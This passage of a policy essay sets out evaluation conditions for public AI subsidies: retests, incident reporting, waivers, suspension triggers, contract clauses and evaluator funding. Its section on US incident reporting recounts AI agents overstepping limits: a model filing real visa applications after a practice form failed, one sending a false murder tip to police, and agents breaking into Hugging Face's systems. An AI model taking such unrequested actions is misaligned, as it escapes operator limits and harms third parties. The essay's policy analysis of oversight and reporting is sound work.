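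| Retest after a model update | Run saved test cases on the new version before relying on it | The recipient, with spot checks by an outsider | Return to the old version, or stop |
| Incident reporting | Report harm and near misses within a fixed time | A body that also hears complaints from the public | Payments stop for hiding an incident, not for having one |
| Public waivers | Publish each exemption with a reason and an end date | Auditors, journalists and the people affected | The exemption lapses |
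| Automatic suspension | Switch the system off when it reaches a limit agreed beforehand | Someone whose job does not depend on the system | It stays off until it passes a new test |
| Money reserved for evaluation | Keep a share of the budget that installers cannot touch | The finance ministry | Spending on new installations stops |

### Counting only assessed systems

Suppose a ministry runs AI agents in 50 of its 100 services and has assessed the agents in 20 of those. If every service with an agent counts, adoption is 50 per cent. If only services with assessed agents count, it is 20 per cent, and the quickest way to raise it is to assess the agents already running in the other 30. The UAE has not published a formula for its 50 per cent target, so it could still choose one that counts only assessed systems.

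Canada has one of the longest records with compulsory assessments, although it did not attach them to an adoption target. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. Before a department uses a system, officials complete a questionnaire about its purpose, its data and the people it affects. The score places the system at one of four levels. Systems at the second level or above need a review by qualified experts, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department must also publish the completed assessment. The directive sets no fixed penalty for departments that skip these steps.

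The Canadian government has published few assessments of its automated tools. When researchers at Western University released a register of about 300 such tools in 2024, the government's open-data site held fewer than 20 assessments. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses, and it left out many older ones. But outsiders could not tell which of the tools without a published assessment were exempt. In late 2025 the government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, which makes it easier to ask about each missing assessment.

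The easiest way to get around this condition is therefore to decide that a system is out of scope. US officials did something similar when they left the Veterans Affairs chatbots unlabelled. A better rule would start from a list of every AI system and require a short written reason for each one that gets no assessment.

Australia is moving in this direction with the second version of its policy for AI in government, which took effect in December 2025 and phases in its main duties over the following year or so. Agencies must name an accountable owner for each use within the policy's scope, assess its impact and keep a register. They share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency, which can use it to spot missing assessments, but they don't have to publish it for the public to check.

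Giving credit for assessed systems also rewards bad assessments, so the central unit has to read some assessments and take back the credit for any it finds empty.

### Preferring assessed products

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority consideration to products that have been through an impact assessment. An amendment in late 2025 added a purchasing preference for AI products in general.

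The two rules can conflict. If no assessed product is available, a buyer can satisfy the newer rule by choosing an unassessed AI product over ordinary software. The government could avoid this by limiting the newer rule's preference for AI to assessed products in high-impact uses.

"Priority consideration" also has no clear value to a supplier. Suppose instead that an assessment added five points out of 100 to a bid, raising the supplier's chance of winning the contract from 30 to 40 per cent. If the contract would bring a profit of 100,000, the points are worth 10,000 per bid. A supplier would not pay 12,000 for an assessment it could use in only one such bid, but it would if it could use the assessment in two. A preference therefore works best in a large market with many similar purchases, and it gives suppliers little reason to assess a system built for one agency.

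Suppliers can game a preference by having one version assessed and selling another, or by preparing for the assessment's exact questions, as a US health records vendor allegedly did to get its certificate. Buyers should check that the assessment covers the version on offer and a use similar to their own.

### What suppliers disclose about their own products

Governments short of evaluators often ask suppliers to provide the evidence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, and more than 300 public bodies use it. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Two researchers scored how much each form disclosed on a three-point scale and settled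 disagreements by discussion.

Vendors explained fairly well what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score for information about training data, and 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those 21, the vendor named a performance measure without giving a number. Vendors who did give numbers tended not to describe the test cases. One claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing", and none reported a test on public data. Some answered the performance question with time savings, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time needed to write a report.

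The study measured disclosure, so it can't show how many vendors had done good tests but kept the results private. Vendors had reasons to withhold results, because the coalition keeps the forms in a searchable registry where competitors or lawyers may read them, and vendors treat the registry as a place to advertise. A vendor might disclose more to a single buyer in confidence. The sample is also small, and the vendors in it chose to take part.

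Still, if a subsidy had required only a completed form, many forms would have qualified with no evidence that the product works. The coalition's review mostly checks whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate. A stricter condition would require the error rate, how the supplier measured it, a description of the test cases and the name of whoever ran the test. It would also let the buyer repeat the test.

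Kuehnert and colleagues found that officials use even weak answers on a form to ask better questions. One vendor wrote that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", so a buyer can at least ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. A vague form can help an evaluator decide what to test, but it is a poor reason to release money.

### Putting the duties into the contract

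Ministries often need the supplier's cooperation to retest, investigate or suspend a system, and the contract is the natural place to require it. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, show how to turn a general principle into a requirement a buyer can check. For "human oversight", for example, the contract can require that staff be able to override every recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision. Typical users try the override in realistic scenarios before the buyer accepts the product. The same method covers updates, since the contract can require the buyer's approval for a new model and a record of which version produced each result. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether buyers who use it get safer systems.

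The European Union already has model clauses for buying AI, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs and cooperate with audits. A lighter version covers other systems. Public bodies can use the clauses now to require by contract some of what the AI Act will not require until December 2027. But the clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract. Unless the buyer also makes a payment depend on meeting the clauses, it has little to withhold when the supplier ignores them.

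The United States went further with GSA's AI contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause covers large language models, and products built on them, when they process government data. It therefore doesn't cover a system that scores benefit claims without a language model.

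The clause gives the government several useful powers:

- It can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety.
- It can suspend use at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the performance problem.
- The supplier must report certain harmful changes to the model within seven days.
- The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
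- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

Will reports that the duty to report changes applies only to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output worse. The supplier judges whether a change meets that test. An update that improves a model on average may not qualify even if it breaks one agency's task, and the supplier may not know that it did. An agency can protect itself by running a few hundred of its own test cases every month and whenever the version number changes.

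The clause also allows the government to test without requiring it to, so a hurried agency can skip the tests. The supplier may also have little money at stake. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier owes at most 25 per cent of the order's value toward the cost of removing the product. That limit would be $250,000 on a $1 million order and 25 cents on a $1 order, like the promotional deals of 2025.

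According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the drafts in August, for instance that they might exclude open-source AI. PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden. GSA narrowed several duties in response.

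Reactions to the final text were mostly relieved. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government may also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear. Her objection applies to any safety condition, because a supplier can't prepare for a test if it can't tell what would fail, and an official can use an unclear test to exclude a company for other reasons.

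### What the US required on incident reporting

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 real visa applications during testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website. Another Anthropic model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded with a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.)

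The task force wrote that this "is not optional", but its full statement cites no statute, sets no deadline in hours or days, and does not define an incident. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), who reproduce the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, also note that it leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a reporting process.

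A week after the statement, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed, explicitly voluntary guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. So in October the US government demanded reports from AI companies but did not create a detailed duty with a stated penalty. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

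A subsidy programme could borrow parts of this guidance, but it would need a wider definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking a significant action that nobody told it to take and so undermining the limits its operator set. That definition covers the visa applications but not a benefits system that wrongly refuses 200 more people a month after an update, because that system is doing its assigned job, but badly. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, although the agencies note that the practices may apply to those who deploy them. A reporting condition for adopters should cover wrong decisions and complaints too, as well as near misses, which the agencies define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

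The Philadelphia case shows why a condition has to set how often someone checks for incidents, as well as a deadline for reporting them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model sent its tip in July, Anthropic discovered it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A rule that allowed 72 hours from discovery would have saved a few days at most.

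Existing laws also have gaps. GovAI, a think tank separate from the coalition behind the FactSheet, examines one incident in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

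Companies also have a reason to write as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a candid report helps engineers fix problems but also gives a plaintiff evidence of what the company knew and when. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. Such leniency probably brings in more reports. It should apply to penalties for the mistake but not for hiding it, and people harmed should still be able to claim compensation.

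Who should report is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Until then, a subsidy contract should name one party that must report even if it thinks another has already done so.

### Waivers and automatic suspension

Some agencies will have good reasons to skip a safeguard. A flood-warning service, for example, might need a new model before the rainy season and have no time for a full review. A public waiver lets it go ahead, and should list the system, the missing safeguard, the official who accepted the risk and the date the exemption ends. US civilian agencies already have to publish summaries of their waivers, but they can avoid needing a waiver by reclassifying the system as low-risk. Officials should therefore have to publish those decisions in the same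 place as waivers and with the same detail.

Agencies can also game waivers by renewing them indefinitely. One remedy is to let an official renew a waiver once, then require approval from outside the agency for any further extension.

Automatic suspension takes the decision away from people who may be reluctant to make it. US civilian agencies had to stop high-impact uses that missed the safety deadline, but that rule depended on paperwork, not on how the system performed. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers, where a given pattern of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, an independent review or suspension. GSA's contract clause gives the government the power to suspend but sets no trigger, so an official still has to choose to use it.

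The trigger for suspending a system is hard to set because the number of errors found in a sample varies by chance. Suppose a benefits office rechecks 200 random cases a month and suspends its AI system if it finds 16 or more errors, which is 8 per cent. If the true error rate stays at an acceptable 5 per cent, the office will still find that many errors in about 4 per cent of months. Over a year, it has a 42 per cent chance of suspending a system that has not changed. If the true rate rises to 7 per cent, the office will find enough errors to suspend the system in only about a third of months.

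For error rates, it is therefore better if the first alarm leads to a larger recheck and only the second stops the system. But if an agent does something serious even once, such as sending money or opening files without permission, the office should stop it the same day and investigate afterwards.

An agency can avoid setting off a trigger by checking easy cases or by classing errors as differences of opinion. Someone outside the agency should choose which cases are checked, and the contract should define an error before the system launches. The agency also needs a way to keep the service running while the system is suspended, or it will find reasons to ignore the trigger.

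### Paying for evaluation where evaluators are scarce

None of these conditions works without people to do the checking. The British government is trying to build a market for AI assurance. Besides its consortium to create a profession, it promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and it expects the domestic market to grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. That forecast is uncertain, and later growth doesn't help a ministry that needs a test now.

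Most countries have far less to start from. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published over ten years for AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight and governance.

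Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main problem is funding, because evaluators will emerge once someone pays for them. They want the development banks and charitable funders that support much of the important AI in these regions to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit from the rule. Good auditors also take time to train, so the argument applies better to the long run than to a programme's first year. As an example, they cite an audit commissioned by the Inter-American Development Bank of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will get worse. The audit, published in 2021, found gaps in data protection and in how hospitals used the system's output.

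A condition that requires an audit should also require that the report be published and that auditors get access to the system. Eticas audited two other systems, and neither report has been published. One system scores 3.9 million children across a country for welfare risk. The auditors found that in practice it detected poverty and often scored children unlike any in its training data. They delivered that report in March 2020. The other system matches job seekers to vacancies. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records across databases, but it could not get access.

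A state with few evaluators can still make the supplier provide a working copy for testing, and withhold the last payment until a summary of the results is public. Both conditions cost little and need no local experts. The state can also share evaluators with its neighbours and accept a foreign test of the underlying product, but it should still check the product on local cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite audits in India in which commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse on Indian users than on Western test data. A few hundred local cases, with correct answers from experienced caseworkers, would reveal a large gap of this kind.

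Such a state could also use a short screening for most systems and save its few full audits for the ones that can do the most damage. Eticas designed a fixed set of screening questions for the Inter-American Development Bank during the pandemic, and the bank later kept them as a permanent tool. If nobody can test a system that decides who loses a benefit or which family gets an inspection, the state can decline to fund it for now.

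### A draft condition for a programme of 100 million

Imagine a programme that gives 100 million to 2,000 organisations, or 50,000 each. For every 100 it spends, 60 goes out on installation, 22 after an independent test, 15 after six months of incident reports, and 3 to evaluators. The contract could read as follows:

1. The programme pays 60 when the recipient has installed and configured the system. A high-harm system may not affect real people yet.
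2. The programme pays 22 when an evaluator it has chosen has tested the system and the recipient has acted on the result. Launching after a pass, fixing a fault and withdrawing the system all count as acting.
3. The programme pays 15 after six monthly reports on errors, complaints, near misses and model versions. An incident does not reduce the payment, but hiding one cancels it. A recipient that withdraws the system early gets the full 15 for an honest final report.
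4. The programme keeps 3 for evaluators, and nobody may spend it on installation.
5. A recipient that keeps using a system after it has failed its test repays the 60. One that switches it off keeps the money.

The last rule reverses the incentive in Japan's programme, where a firm that stops using its software may have to repay the subsidy. The rule could tempt a firm to buy useless software and then stop using it, so the subsidy should cover only part of the price.

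If recipients had to pay for their own tests, the condition would not work for small firms. Suppose a full test costs 12,000. An organisation with the average grant has 18,500 at stake in the last two instalments, so the test is worth its cost. An organisation with a grant of 25,000 has only 9,250 at stake, so it would do better to keep the first 15,000 and skip the test. The test is worth its cost only for grants above about 32,400. Requiring organisations that skip the test to repay the first instalment would prevent this, but many small firms would then not apply. The programme therefore pays the evaluator.

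A full test for everyone would cost 24 million, but the budget for evaluators is only 3 million. At the pace of Singapore's pilot, the 2,000 tests would also take about 39 years. The duties therefore have to vary with the harm a system could do.

| Possible harm | Recipients | Example | What the programme requires | Cost to the evaluation fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,600 | Summarising meetings | A product from a shared list of 40, which evaluators test once for everyone; launch at any time | 40 × 12,000 = 480,000 |
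| Medium | 300 | Answering customers' questions about refunds | A product from the same list, plus a short check on the recipient's own cases before launch | 300 × 3,000 = 900,000 |
| High | 100 | Screening job applicants | A full test of the finished system before it affects anyone | 100 × 12,000 = 1,200,000 |

This comes to 2.58 million. If a short check takes a quarter of the work of a full test, the programme needs the equivalent of 215 full tests. At the Singapore pace, evaluators would need just over four years. At three times that pace, they would need about 17 months. Low-harm users would barely notice the delay, because they can launch while they wait for the second instalment. High-harm applicants would have to queue, and the programme should admit them only as fast as evaluators can test them.

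The remaining danger is sham tests. A larger reward does not make a genuine test more attractive than a fake one, so the programme has to check the evaluators' work. Suppose an evaluator can save 8,000 by writing a report without doing most of the testing, but would lose fees and future contracts worth 100,000 if caught. Faking then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 8 per cent. Repeating one test in ten is enough to deter it if every repeat exposes a fake. If only half of them do, the programme has to repeat about one in six. Officials may still hesitate to ban an evaluator that cheats, because in a country with 16 evaluators, each ban removes about 6 per cent of the testing capacity.

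Repeating a tenth of the tests costs another 258,000, which leaves 162,000 in the fund, enough for only 13 full retests after model updates. Retesting the 40 shared products and the 100 high-harm systems once would cost 840,000, even at the half price that comes from reusing test cases. On these figures, the draft sets aside too little for evaluation. Moving 1 million of the 60 million for installation to the evaluators would cover the gap.

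Recipients could also fake the incident reports, most simply by reporting nothing. The earlier test helps to catch this. If a system handles 1,000 cases a month and the evaluator measured an error rate of 2 per cent, the recipient should see about 120 errors in six months. If one error in 20 is serious enough to report, the programme should expect about six reports. An honest recipient that looked properly would have roughly a 0.25 per cent chance of finding none. The programme could therefore visit recipients with blank returns first, although a blank return would not prove that anyone lied.

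A government that mandates adoption can give its ministries credit towards the target in stages, in the same order as it would release subsidy instalments. An agent might earn no credit when installed, half credit after an independent test, and full credit after six months of reports. If a ministry had installed 50 agents, of which 30 had been tested and 10 of those 30 also had six months of reports, it would score 20 out of 50, and its minister would have a reason to ask for more evaluators.
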